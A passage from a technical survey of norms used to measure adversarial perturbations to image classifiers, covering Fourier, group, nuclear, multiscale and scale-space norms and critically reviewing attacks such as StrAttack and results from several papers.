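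These rates don't measure robustness within a fixed ball, because SmoothFool sets no radius. Smoother perturbations tend to be larger, so some of the rise in success may come from size. Dabouei and colleagues argue that people notice smooth changes less and may take them for shadows, and that the object stays recognisable, but they report no test with human observers. The experiments do show that networks of that period had many smooth adversarial perturbations, and that a defence against one band of frequencies could leave a network vulnerable to another.

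### The Fourier-l∞ norm

All the frequency weights so far enter a sum of squares. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, instead limit the strongest single wave:

‖δ̂‖∞ = max |δ̂(u, v)| ≤ ε,

where the Fourier transform has the same scaling as above. This is a true norm, since a perturbation with no waves is zero. Its dual is the sum of the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients.

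The Fourier-l∞ norm came out of a theorem about training. Consider a network that applies one convolution and then one linear layer, with no nonlinear step between them, so that its output is wᵀx for a single combined weight vector w. Gunasekar and colleagues had shown that gradient descent drives the direction of w toward the separating classifier with the smallest sum of Fourier magnitudes |ŵ(u, v)|, for almost all linearly separable data and under conditions on the step size and on convergence. For linear classifiers, minimising the dual norm of the weights is equivalent to maximising the size of perturbation that every training point can withstand. Faghri and colleagues conclude that ordinary training makes such a network as robust as possible to Fourier-l∞ perturbations of its training data. The norm therefore describes what a simple convolutional network tolerates rather than what people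 notice.

The flat and checkerboard perturbations are each a single wave, and both measure 32c. The block and scattered perturbations both measure 8c, because the strongest wave in each is the average brightness, which is the same in both. The Fourier-l∞ norm therefore doesn't distinguish the perturbations within either pair. Exchanging one frequency for another doesn't change this norm, just as exchanging pixels doesn't change an lp-norm. Faghri and colleagues allow a separate limit for each frequency, which removes this symmetry and lets them restrict an attack to a chosen band.

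The unweighted norm measures how strongly a perturbation concentrates in a few waves. Changing one pixel of a 32 × 32 grey image from black to white gives every coefficient the magnitude 1/32, which is just under 8/255, so a ball of radius 8/255 contains that change. The same ball allows shifting every pixel equally by only a quarter of one grey level.

### Scrambling the phases

Every frequency-weighted l2 norm depends only on the magnitudes |δ̂(u, v)|, not the phases, so a localized perturbation can have the same norm as one spread over the whole image. For example, we can keep the magnitude of each of the block's waves but randomize the phases, with opposite phases at (u, v) and (−u, −v) to keep the pixel values real. The crests then no longer line up to form a square, and the block becomes a blotchy texture over the whole image. Its l2 blur norm is still 29.8c, and its IMED size, Sobolev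 norm of every order, roughness and Fourier-l∞ norm are also unchanged.

This is consistent with the earlier tables, in which the block and the scattered pixels had different l2 blur norms. Those two perturbations differ in frequency as well as in locality, and the norms pass the locality test because of the difference in frequency.

Perlin and Bustamante (2014), in *A Robust Quantitative Comparison Criterion of Two Signals*, recommend a Sobolev norm because it includes phase. They divide the norm of the difference between two signals by the sum of the signals' norms. For two signals made of the same 50 waves at the same strengths, this ratio rose from 0.017 to 0.71 as they perturbed the phases of one signal more strongly, because the phases of the two signals affect how strong the waves in their difference are. The norm still does not depend on the phases of the difference itself, which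 for an adversarial example is the perturbation.

Unlike a frequency-weighted l2 norm, the l∞ blur norm depends on whether the crests of a perturbation's frequency components coincide, because it measures the largest value after blurring. For example, a single pixel changed by 1 has the same strength at every frequency as random noise with a typical change of 1/32 per pixel, so every frequency-weighted l2 norm gives them the same size. After the [1 4 1]/6 blur, the single pixel has a peak of 0.44, while the noise typically peaks at around 0.05. The l∞ blur norm also depends on frequency, and gives the checkerboard a ninth of the size it gives the flat perturbation.

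The l∞ blur norm does not measure how much of the image changes. A change of 4c over one 8 × 8 square and a change of 4c over the entire image both have a norm of 4c, although the second alters sixteen times as many pixels.

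## Norms that measure the perturbation region by region

Blurring lets opposite changes cancel, so a blur norm poorly measures how much an attacker has altered any one part of the image. Another family of norms measures the change inside each small region, using absolute or squared values to prevent this cancellation, then combines the regional amounts into a single number. The combining rule determines whether a concentrated change has a large or small norm.

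### Inner and outer norms

Divide the pixels into groups, such as cells of 4 × 4 pixels, and let δ_g be the part of the perturbation that lies in group g. A group norm is

N(δ) = ( Σ_g ‖δ_g‖ₚʳ )^(1/r),

where p is the inner exponent, r is the outer exponent and the sum runs over the groups. For r = ∞, the norm is the largest regional amount. In a colour image, a group usually holds all three channels of its pixels. The formula gives a true norm whenever every pixel belongs to at least one group.

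If the groups do not overlap, the norm depends on how the changes are arranged only when r and p differ. When r = p, the formula reduces to the ordinary lp-norm, whatever the groups are.

Groups may also overlap, as when a 4 × 4 window slides over the image one pixel at a time. One such norm is the largest root-mean-square change in any window. It can be computed by squaring every entry of δ, blurring the squares with a 4 × 4 box filter, and taking the square root of the largest result.

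The table gives this norm for the four test perturbations, followed by three group norms on a fixed grid of 4 × 4 cells. All three use p = 2 inside the cells and differ only in the outer exponent.

| Perturbation | Largest root-mean-square change, sliding window | Cells, r = 1 | Cells, r = 2 | Cells, r = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | c | 256c | 32c | 4c |
| Checkerboard | c | 256c | 32c | 4c |
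| Block | 4c | 64c | 32c | 16c |
| Scattered | c | 256c | 32c | 4c |

The flat and checkerboard patterns have the same size in every column, so these norms fail the frequency test. They pass the locality test except at r = 2, where dividing the image into cells has no effect. The scattered pixels have the same size as the flat pattern because each cell contains the same total energy in both.

Scrambling the phases of the block's waves leaves every frequency-weighted l2 norm unchanged, but it typically raises the block's size in the r = 1 column from 64c to more than 200c.

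With a fixed grid, the norm depends on a pixel's position only through the cell that contains it. Rearranging the changes within a cell doesn't affect the norm, and neither does swapping the changes in one cell with those in another. A perturbation of two cells therefore has the same norm whether the cells touch or lie at opposite corners of the image.

### What the outer exponent permits

For outer exponent r, the block's size divided by the flat pattern's size is 4^(1 − 2/r), which is 1/4 at r = 1 and 4 at r = ∞. Summing the regional amounts (r = 1) therefore favours concentrated changes, while taking the largest amount (r = ∞) penalises them.

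The sum and the maximum allow very different perturbations. If each radius is just large enough for the attacker to brighten the whole image by 8 of the 255 grey levels, then under the sum the attacker can instead brighten one 8 × 8 square by 128 levels, or turn two 4 × 4 cells from black to white. Under the maximum, each cell's root-mean-square change is limited to 8 levels, but every cell can reach that limit at once. One pixel in each cell can therefore change by 32 levels if the cell's other pixels stay the same.

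A linear classifier with weights w shows how an attacker would use each limit. If the sum of the cells' l2 norms is at most ε, the score can change by at most

ε · max_g ‖w_g‖₂,

and the attacker achieves this by spending everything in the cell with the largest weights. If instead the largest cell norm is at most ε, the bound is ε · Σ_g ‖w_g‖₂, and the best attack uses every cell with nonzero weights. These expressions are the dual norms for a grid without overlaps. *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* gives the corresponding dual for sums of Schatten norms, which apply an lp-norm to the singular values of a matrix. It also writes down group norms with a general outer exponent but keeps r = 1 in its experiments, because a sum concentrates the perturbation in a few areas.

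The right exponent depends on the threat. A sum suits large changes to a small area, such as a sticker or a stain on the lens. If completely altering one small area could change the class, as with a digit on a price tag, a maximum is a better fit.

### Fixed cells and sliding windows

The position test shows a weakness of fixed grids. With 8 × 8 cells and r = 1, the block fills one cell and has size 32c. Moving it four pixels sideways splits it between two cells and raises its size to 45.3c. With r = ∞, the same move lowers the size from 32c to 22.6c. An attacker limited by the largest cell norm could therefore use a stronger patch by placing it across a boundary.

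A window that slides one pixel at a time, wrapping around at the edges, removes this dependence. Summing the l2 norms of all 1,024 windows gives 4,096c for the flat, checkerboard and scattered perturbations and about 1,338c for the block, wherever it lies. The block's sum is about a third of the others, compared with a quarter on the 4 × 4 grid, because windows that only partly overlap the block also add to its sum.

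Real images do not wrap around, so windows that stay inside the border cover pixels near the edge less often. A corner pixel lies in one 4 × 4 window and a pixel well inside the image lies in sixteen, so the same single-pixel change contributes one-sixteenth as much to the sum over windows in a corner as it does near the centre. Extending the image past its border or reweighting the windows would correct this.

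### StrAttack

*Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) brought the sum of group l2 norms into research on adversarial examples. The formula comes from the group lasso, a statistical method that selects variables in whole groups. The paper's attack, StrAttack, forms the groups by sliding a square mask over the image. The groups overlap if the mask moves by less than its own width at each step.

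StrAttack does not use the group norm as a limit on the attacker. It minimises

f(x + δ, t) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ Σ_g ‖δ_g‖₂,

where f is low when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label t, and γ and τ set the importance of the other two terms. Two hard limits also apply: no pixel value may change by more than a set amount, and the altered image must stay within the valid brightness range.

Several of these terms have no gradient at some points, so Xu and colleagues split the problem into simpler ones with a standard method called ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers). One step produces the group structure. Given a proposed perturbation v, it replaces each group by

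(1 − θ/‖v_g‖₂)₊ · v_g,

where θ is a threshold proportional to τ and the subscript + turns negative values into zero. The step subtracts θ from the l2 norm of every group and erases groups that start below θ. With 4 × 4 cells and θ = 5c, it would erase the flat, checkerboard and scattered perturbations completely, while the block would keep 11/16 of its strength.

When groups overlap, the method needs a separate copy of the perturbation for each group, so memory use grows with the number of groups. An optional second stage keeps the unchanged pixels fixed and optimises the rest without the group term.

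The main experiments compared StrAttack with the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which looks for a perturbation with a small l2 norm. Xu and colleagues took 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked every image once for each of the nine wrong labels. On ImageNet, they used 100 images with nine random target labels each. Groups covered 13 × 13 pixels on ImageNet and apparently 2 × 2 on the other two collections. Both attacks reached 100% success in the average case, with these mean sizes:

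| Images | Attack | Values changed | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 493 | 21.3 | 1.90 | 0.528 |
| MNIST | StrAttack | 119 | 18.1 | 2.16 | 0.470 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 2,956 | 12.1 | 0.347 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 | StrAttack | 487 | 7.1 | 0.353 | 0.050 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 263,140 | 198 | 0.68 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | StrAttack | 52,328 | 152 | 1.06 | 0.075 |

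StrAttack changed between a sixth and a quarter as many values. The l2-norm stayed roughly the same on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it rose by more than half and the l∞-norm rose by a factor of 2.5. Xu and colleagues nevertheless present the sparsity as not increasing lp size. They also write that StrAttack had a smaller l∞-norm on CIFAR-10, but their results show a larger one.

Overlapping groups gave less sparse perturbations on CIFAR-10, with 562 values changed, but the mean l2-norm fell to 0.328. This is lower than the figure for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the l2-norm directly, so on many of these images that attack cannot have found the smallest l2 perturbation.

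StrAttack's sparse pattern was not simply the strongest part of an ordinary perturbation. When Xu and colleagues deleted the smallest changes from the Carlini–Wagner perturbations until they were as sparse as StrAttack's, only 6.7% still worked. StrAttack also placed more of its perturbation in the regions that a class activation map highlights as contributing most to a given label. Over 500 ImageNet examples, the ratio of the perturbation's l2-norm inside those regions to its total l2-norm averaged 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for Carlini–Wagner.

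Concentrating the changes barely raised the success rate against a network trained to resist l∞ perturbations on MNIST. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, StrAttack and an l∞ version of Carlini–Wagner each succeeded on 10% of images. At 0.4, StrAttack succeeded on 99% and Carlini–Wagner on 96%. StrAttack changed 279 pixels on average, while Carlini–Wagner changed 723.

These figures show that networks have adversarial perturbations confined to a few regions, with lp-norms not much larger than those of perturbations that cover the whole image. They do not measure robustness within a ball of the group norm, because Xu and colleagues neither fixed a radius nor reported the norm's values.

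### Choosing the region beforehand

StrAttack selects its regions during the optimisation. *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples* (Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues, 2020) fixes them in advance by multiplying each step of an ordinary attack by a mask of zeros and ones. This amounts to giving every pixel outside the region an infinite weight in the norm.

They made perturbations with one of three ImageNet networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and tested whether these also fooled another. For each pair of networks, they started with 2,000 images on which an unrestricted attack had transferred. They then repeated the attack on only a central square, a frame along the border, or randomly chosen pixels, with each mask covering 17%, 28% or 45% of the image. On average, 76% of the restricted attacks still transferred.

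Perturbing the same number of pixels was more effective in some places than in others. For attacks made on AlexNet and tested on ResNet-50, the mean l2-norm was 6.39 without a mask. At about 17% coverage, it was 5.33 for the central square, 7.41 for the random pixels and 10.1 for the frame. This is unsurprising because photographs usually show their subject near the middle, but a norm that weights every position equally cannot reflect the difference.

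The title's claim about lp-norms needs qualifying, because the mean l2-norm fell for some masks and rose for others, while the mean l∞-norm rose for every mask and every pair of networks. However, Ozbulak and colleagues point out that 43% of individual restricted perturbations had a smaller l∞-norm than their unrestricted counterparts. The means for masked attacks also cover only the images on which those attacks still transferred. If the excluded images were harder to attack, their exclusion explains some of the apparent reduction in l2-norm.

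### Nuclear norms

The inner norm of a group does not have to be an lp-norm. Treat one colour channel of the perturbation, or a rectangle cut from it, as a matrix M. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns,

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which each uᵢ is a profile down the rows, each vᵢ is a profile across the columns, and all profiles have length 1 and are perpendicular to the others of their kind. The strengths σᵢ ≥ 0 are the singular values, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank. The nuclear norm, also called the trace norm, is σ₁ + σ₂ + …, while the l2-norm is the square root of σ₁² + σ₂² + …. The two are equal for a matrix of rank one and differ most when all the singular values are equal.

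Random noise that changes every pixel by +c or −c has the same l2-norm as the four test perturbations, but its nuclear norm is about 154c, compared with 32c for each of those rank-one patterns. The nuclear norm therefore separates noise from the checkerboard, although both vary rapidly from pixel to pixel. It is lower for patterns that are regular along the rows and columns. A vertical line of brightness a, one pixel wide and 32 pixels tall, has a nuclear norm of 5.7a, while a diagonal line through the same number of pixels has one of 32a because each of its rows is different.

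*Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* also proposes a group version,

N(δ) = Σ_g w_g ‖δ_g‖_*,

where ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm and w_g is a positive weight for each group. The weights can allow larger changes in strongly textured regions, where people are less likely to notice them. For the test perturbations on 4 × 4 cells with equal weights, the sizes are the same as in the r = 1 column above, since each pattern also has rank one inside every cell. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2022), in *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks*, treat structured perturbation sets of this kind in a later journal article.

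The 2020 experiments use the Frank–Wolfe method, which adds one rank-one pattern to the perturbation at each step. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each of three ResNet-18 networks classified correctly. The second network was adversarially trained against l∞ attacks. The third used ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and fills them in, assuming that natural images are close to low rank.

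| Network | No attack | Nuclear, radius 1 | Nuclear, radius 3 | l∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.9 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 81.3 | 44.3 | 3.1 | 50.0 |
| ME-Net | 92.1 | 29.7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The adversarially trained network's accuracy collapsed under the nuclear attack at radius 3, but the perturbations had a mean l2-norm of 3.37, twice the 1.68 of the l∞ attack. At radius 1, the nuclear attack's mean l2-norm was only 1.38, and it still reduced accuracy slightly more than the l∞ attack did. Comparing the attacks by l2-norm also favours the nuclear attack, because an l∞ attack is not designed to keep the l2-norm low.

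The nuclear attack had no consistent advantage against ME-Net, even though that defense relies on attacks lacking low-rank structure. On a ResNet-50 with ME-Net, accuracy was 17.8% under the nuclear attack at radius 3 and 9.1% under the l∞ attack.

The perturbations had the intended structure. On the adversarially trained ResNet-18, the mean nuclear norm was 0.91 for the nuclear attack at radius 1 and 3.88 for the l∞ attack. These must be averages per colour channel, because a matrix's nuclear norm is never smaller than its l2-norm. If the three channels have equal energy, the nuclear norm is about 1.1 times the l2-norm for the nuclear attack and 4 times for the l∞ attack, compared with 4.8 times for random noise.

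The 2020 paper describes the visible effect of nuclear perturbations as blurring and proposes group norms to blur chosen parts of an image. The norm does not enforce blurring, because a checkerboard perturbation has the same norm as a flat one of the same amplitude. The smoothness in the published examples must come from the networks' gradients or from the way the attack builds the perturbation. The paper's only test of imperceptibility is visual inspection, which puts the threshold at about 1 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet.

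### A budget for the image and a cap for each value

Two papers from October 2026 limit the total change and the local change together. Their perturbation sets require

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B and |δᵢ| ≤ c₀ for every i,

where B is the budget for the whole image and c₀ is a cap on each pixel value. Together, the two limits form the unit ball of a single norm, the larger of ‖δ‖₁/B and ‖δ‖∞/c₀. Every value is its own region, so this norm ignores arrangement.

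An l1 budget alone permits a few very large changes, and l1 attacks tend to make them. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much the attacks depend on such changes. They ran three established l1 attacks against six networks with ordinary training, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The main budgets were 20 on ImageNet and 4 on the CIFAR images, where a budget of 4 is enough to change four of an image's 3,072 values from zero to the maximum. They then lowered the cap on the size of each change in steps from 64/255 to 2/255.

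In all 18 combinations, a cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success. At the tightest cap that met this standard, the median attack kept 97% of its success while its largest change shrank by about 80%. For one attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate only from 89% to 85%.

The attacks worked well under the cap only when it was enforced during the search. On CIFAR-10, one attack succeeded 4% of the time when its finished perturbations were clipped at 16/255, but 92% of the time when the cap was applied at every step. The large changes these attacks usually made were therefore mostly unnecessary, at least against ordinary networks.

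Results were more mixed for adversarially trained networks. Against a transformer trained to resist l∞ perturbations, the strongest attack tested kept less than 95% of its success rate under every cap, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This makes sense, since that training targets small changes spread over many pixels. Against a network trained to resist l1 perturbations, a cap of 32/255 reduced the same attack's success rate only slightly, but the attack had succeeded on fewer than 9% of images even without the cap.

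The retention figures compare two imperfect searches. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so a cap could never help an ideal attack. Yet on an ImageNet vision transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. The uncapped search had missed many successful perturbations. In a separate test on a ResNet-50, running the attack five times instead of once reduced a similar gap from 4 percentage points to 2.

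Shirian and colleagues measure concentration by effective support, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals s when s values change by the same magnitude and the rest don't change. It is 1,024 for the flat and checkerboard perturbations and 64 for the block and scattered ones, so a perturbation counts as concentrated if it changes few values, wherever they are in the image. Capping the l2-norm of each 4 × 4 cell would distinguish the block perturbation from the scattered one, but the study did not test a regional cap.

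Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, ask where an attacker should use a shared perturbation budget when each pixel can take only a small part of it. They allowed an average change of 4/255 per value and gave each pixel a random cap. The caps averaged 12/255, so an attacker must change about a third of the values to use the whole budget.

Their attack starts with an importance map M. At each pixel, the map records how strongly the score of the correct class responds to a small change in the original image, scaled so that the average is 1. The attack then maximises its usual objective plus a reward proportional to

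Σᵢ (Mᵢ − 1) · |δᵢ|,

with a slightly smoothed absolute value. Changes at pixels of above-average importance earn a bonus, and changes elsewhere incur a penalty. The reward alters the search but leaves the perturbation set as it was.

Across ten adversarially trained networks, the guided attack beat the best of three other attacks by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points. It placed 19% to 30% of its total change in the most important tenth of the image, while the other attacks placed about 11% there, hardly more than the 10% that an even spread would give.

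Part of this gain came simply from distributing the perturbation unevenly. On CIFAR-10, a reward based on a randomly shuffled map raised success from 10.2% to 14.2%, and the true map raised it to 19.6%. Leaving out the −1, so that every change earned a reward, cut success to 3.9%. Giving every pixel the same cap of 12/255 did not change the guided attack's success on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

The three other attacks probably did not come close to the worst perturbation in the set, because even a meaningless map improved the search. Shirian and Vadaei acknowledge that an attack adapted from one designed for l1 budgets was still stronger than theirs in separate comparisons. Their perturbations also had larger local changes and scored worse on perceptual similarity, despite using no more of the total budget.

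If a defender weighted each pixel in the norm by an importance map, the norm would depend on the classifier, because the map is computed from the classifier's gradients. Each network would then have a different definition of a small change, so two networks could not be compared on the same test.

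## Norms that combine several scales

A blur norm has a kernel of one width, and a regional norm usually has cells of one size. Any single size misses some perturbations. Suppose an attacker brightens one square of a 32 × 32 image by an amount *a*. The table gives the largest average change in any window, for squares and windows of three sizes.

| Width of the brightened square | 2 × 2 windows | 8 × 8 windows | 32 × 32 window |
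|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | a/16 | a/256 |
| 8 | a | a | a/16 |
| 32 | a | a | a |

With 2 × 2 windows, all three changes have the same size, although the largest covers 256 times the area of the smallest. With a 32 × 32 window, their sizes differ, but limiting the window's average to 8/255 would let an attacker turn any 32 pixels from black to white. Using many window sizes together avoids this trade-off, but different ways of combining the measurements can give opposite results.

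### The largest window sum

The multiresolution norm comes from statistics, where it goes back to work by Nemirovski in 1985. Grasmair, Li and Munk (2018), in *Variational Multiscale Nonparametric Regression*, define it as

N(δ) = max over B of |Σ_{i∈B} δᵢ| / √n(B),

where B runs over a collection of square windows of many sizes and n(B) is the number of pixels in B. Opposite changes inside a window cancel, as they do under a blur.

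The norm divides by the square root of n(B) because dividing by n(B) itself would give the average change in each window. No average can exceed the largest single change, so the norm would reduce to the l∞-norm. With the square root, a square of width s brightened by a has size s · a, so the three squares in the table above have sizes 2a, 8a and 32a.

The simplest collection of windows consists of the whole 32 × 32 image, its four quarters, their quarters, and so on down to single pixels, for a total of 1,365 windows. The next table shows the largest value of |sum|/√n(B) at each window width for the four test perturbations.

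| Window width | Flat | Checkerboard | Block | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | c | 4c | 4c |
| 2 | 2c | 0 | 8c | 2c |
| 4 | 4c | 0 | 16c | c |
| 8 | 8c | 0 | 32c | 2c |
| 16 | 16c | 0 | 16c | 4c |
| 32 | 32c | 0 | 8c | 8c |
| **Norm** | **32c** | **c** | **32c** | **8c** |

The flat and block perturbations have the same norm as in l2, and no perturbation can exceed its l2-norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum over a window is at most √n(B) times the l2-norm of the changes inside it:

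|Σ_{i∈B} 1 · δᵢ| ≤ √n(B) · (Σ_{i∈B} δᵢ²)^(1/2) ≤ √n(B) · ‖δ‖₂.

Dividing by √n(B) gives N(δ) ≤ ‖δ‖₂. The two are equal exactly when the perturbation is constant on one of the windows and zero elsewhere. If the collection includes single pixels, the norm is also at least ‖δ‖∞, so

‖δ‖∞ ≤ N(δ) ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

Without the single pixels, the checkerboard would have size zero and N would be only a seminorm.

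With the halving windows, the block's size depends on its position. If the block moves four pixels sideways, it straddles two 8 × 8 windows and its size drops from 32c to 16c. Using every square window at every position restores the 32c and raises the size of the scattered perturbation only slightly, to 8.8c. A 32 × 32 image contains 11,440 such windows. Using only widths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, still at every position, reduces the number to 3,741 and gives the block 32c wherever it lies. Grasmair and colleagues recommend sparse collections of this sort for large problems.

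This norm also depends on the phases of a perturbation's waves, unlike a frequency-weighted l2-norm. Randomizing the block's phases typically roughly halves its norm.

### Telling noise from smooth signals

Statisticians use the multiresolution norm because it separates random noise from smooth signals. If each pixel changes by +c or −c, independently and with equal probability, the sum over a window B is typically around c√n(B), so dividing by √n(B) gives about c for every window size. The probability that a particular window's value exceeds t · c is at most 2e^(−t²/2). With t = 5, adding this bound over the 1,365 halving windows gives a probability of at most about 1% that the norm of the noise exceeds 5c.

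An image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has about 1.4 million halving windows, but the same 1% threshold rises only to about 6.2c, while the flat pattern's norm grows from 32c to 1,024c. For an image of n pixels, the norm of a smooth pattern grows in proportion to √n and that of noise only in proportion to √(log n).

Grasmair and colleagues compare the multiresolution norm with lp-norms in an example where an estimated curve differs from the true one by a smooth bump plus random noise. Both parts of the error grow like n in the l1-norm and like √n in the l2-norm, so neither norm distinguishes them. The l∞-norm does, unless the bump is very narrow. A sum over a window that matches the bump separates the two at any width, but requires knowing where the bump is. Taking the maximum over all windows removes that requirement. Their estimator is the smoothest curve whose difference from the data has a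 multiresolution norm below a threshold set by the noise.

As with IMED, insensitivity to noise is a drawback when the norm is used to limit an attacker. With a radius of 1, the attacker may shift the brightness of the whole image by 1/32, which is about 8/255, or that of an 8 × 8 square by 1/8. But the same radius allows strong random noise and a checkerboard of any strength that fits the brightness scale. A defender could add a separate limit on roughness, which would exclude the noise, while the limit on window sums would still exclude strong shading. Grasmair and colleagues state an inequality, extending one of Nemirovski's, which implies that a smooth function with a small multiresolution norm is also small in every lp-type norm. For images, their measure of smoothness has to involve at least second derivatives.

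The dual norm shows which linear classifiers such an attacker could exploit. For a classifier with score wᵀx, the largest change in the score is the radius times

min Σ_B |a_B| · √n(B), over all ways of writing w as Σ_B a_B · 1_B,

where 1_B is the image that equals 1 on B and 0 elsewhere. If every weight is 1, the whole image serves as the only window and the dual norm is 32. If the weights alternate between +1 and −1, the dual norm is 1,024, because the classifier is fully exposed to a checkerboard. The two sets of weights have the same lp-norms, but under this threat the classifier that relies on fine detail is 32 times more exposed.

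### Averaging over all window sizes

The mix-norm replaces the maximum with an average. Mathew and colleagues introduced it to measure how well a fluid has been stirred, and Thiffeault gives the definition for one dimension. Let d(x, w) be the mean of δ over an interval of width w centred at x, on a line of length L whose ends join. Then

Φ(δ)² = (1/L²) ∫∫ d(x, w)² dx dw,

with both integrals running from 0 to L. In two dimensions, discs of varying size take the place of intervals.

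Averaging a single wave with k cycles over a window of width w multiplies it by sin(πkw/L)/(πkw/L). Windows much narrower than a cycle leave the wave almost unchanged, and wider ones nearly cancel it. Squaring this factor and averaging over all widths gives about 1/(2k), so the squared mix-norm weights each wave roughly in proportion to 1/k. A Sobolev norm of order −1/2 has the same weighting, and Thiffeault reports that the two norms are equivalent, meaning their ratio stays between fixed bounds.

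For the four test perturbations, the Sobolev norm of order −1/2 is 32c for flat, 2.7c for checkerboard, 12.1c for block and 8.8c for scattered. It discounts fine detail less than the order −1 norm, which was 0.23c for the checkerboard. Halving the scale of every detail divides the norm of the non-constant part of the pattern by about √2 at order −1/2 and by about 2 at order −1.

Thiffeault also explains that, for a sequence of patterns with average zero and bounded l2-norm, these negative-order norms go to zero exactly when the patterns' inner product with every fixed pattern goes to zero. A linear classifier with fixed weights therefore responds less and less as a pattern becomes finer. The theorem gives no protection at a given resolution, however, because it describes ever finer images. On an image with a fixed number of pixels, the refinement has to stop at the checkerboard, and a classifier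 can have weights that match it.

### Scale-space norms

Leeb studied a more general sum over scales. Leeb (2026), in *On the stability of scale-space metrics*, blurs a function with a sequence of Gaussian kernels and adds up the results. In two dimensions the kernel at scale τ is

G_τ(x) = e^(−|x|²/τ) / (πτ),

so √τ is a measure of its width. The scales shrink by a constant factor, τ_k = τ₀ωᵏ for k = 0, 1, 2, …, usually with ω = 1/2. The norm is

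N(δ) = ( Σ_k τ_k^(pα/2) · ‖G_{τ_k} * δ‖ᵣᵖ )^(1/p).

The exponent r specifies the norm applied to each blurred copy, p specifies the norm that combines the results, and α > 0 determines how quickly the weights fall toward fine scales. These norms are equivalent to the duals of Besov norms, which measure smoothness scale by scale.

With p = r = 2, the sum is a frequency-weighted l2-norm whose squared weights decrease as the frequency to the power −2α. It then behaves like a Sobolev norm of order −α, so α = 1/2 corresponds to the mix-norm. Like all frequency-weighted l2-norms, it does not depend on phases.

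Other exponents make the norm sensitive to how localized a perturbation is. With p = 1, r = ∞ and α = 1, the norm is a weighted sum of the peaks that remain after each blur. If the widest kernel has τ₀ = 256 square pixels, the flat, checkerboard, block and scattered perturbations have norms of about 55c, 1.2c, 80c and 22c. The block now has a larger norm than the flat pattern because narrow kernels preserve its peak of 4c. Nearly all of the checkerboard's 1.2c comes from kernels narrower than a pixel, so its norm would be close to zero if the sum excluded those kernels.

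#### Separating the scales with band-pass filters

Each Gaussian blur keeps all frequencies below some cutoff, so a coarse wave contributes to every term. The difference of two successive blurs, G_{τ_k} − G_{τ_{k+1}}, keeps only a band of frequencies. Leeb proves that replacing the blurs with these differences, and adding one term for the coarsest blur, gives an equivalent norm. The original norm is at most C/(1 − ω^(α/2)) times the new one, and the new one is at most C times the original, where C is a fixed constant. The first bound is finite because the weights decrease geometrically, which limits the effect of counting the same wave repeatedly. As α approaches zero, the weights barely decrease and the bound grows without limit. With ω = 1/2, the factor 1/(1 − ω^(α/2)) is 3.4 for α = 1 and 29 for α = 0.1.

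Leeb presents this as a known result with a new elementary proof. *The pointwise multiscale texture operator* (Fernández García and Fernández Muñiz, 2026) uses the same filters to define norms for texture and shows that these are also equivalent to Besov and Sobolev norms. The definition starts from the rate at which a blurred image changes as the blur widens. For the wave cos(ωx), where ω now denotes frequency, this rate is largest when the Gaussian's standard deviation is 1/ω. A wave that repeats every 32 pixels gives its largest response at a standard deviation of about 5 pixels, and one that repeats every 2 pixels at about a third of a pixel. A constant gives no response at any width, so a limit on an attacker also needs the term for the coarsest blur.

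The same sequences converge under equivalent norms, but the norms are not interchangeable when choosing a perturbation set. Their values for a particular perturbation can differ by a factor of ten, which in an attack can be the difference between a faint change and one that makes the object unrecognizable.

#### Stability under small displacements

Leeb's main results bound the distance between an image f and a deformed version of it. Suppose the deformation moves each point by at most h, with h < √τ₀, and does not increase the image's lr-norm. Then the distance is at most a constant times ‖f‖ᵣ · h^α if α < 1, and a constant times ‖f‖ᵣ · h if α > 1. At α = 1 the bound has an extra logarithmic factor. Small displacements therefore always produce small distances, unlike in the l2-norm, where moving a thin line by its own width changes the image more than erasing the line does.

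The proof treats coarse and fine scales separately:

1. At a scale with √τ ≥ h, a displacement of h changes the blurred image by at most a constant times ‖f‖ᵣ · h/√τ, because the kernel hardly changes over that distance.
2. At finer scales, the difference between the blurred images is at most 2‖f‖ᵣ, however the details have moved.
3. The weights τ^(α/2) make the fine-scale terms small enough for the sum to have the stated size.

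The theorem applies only to deformations that preserve total brightness by dimming the image where they stretch it. An ordinary image warp moves pixel values without dimming them, so the theorem covers it only if it preserves area, as shifts and rotations do. The theorem also leaves the constant unspecified, so it shows how the distance shrinks with h but doesn't give a usable radius.

Leeb wanted to compare projections of molecules in electron microscopy, where images are noisy and have unknown rotations. The paper also proves that the metric is robust to additive noise, so an attacker's fine noise would again add little to the distance. For r = 2, the computing time for an n × n image grows only like n² log n. With p = r = 1 and α < 1, the metric is equivalent to a transport distance, which depends on how much brightness must move, and how far, to turn one image into the other.

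### Wavelet budgets

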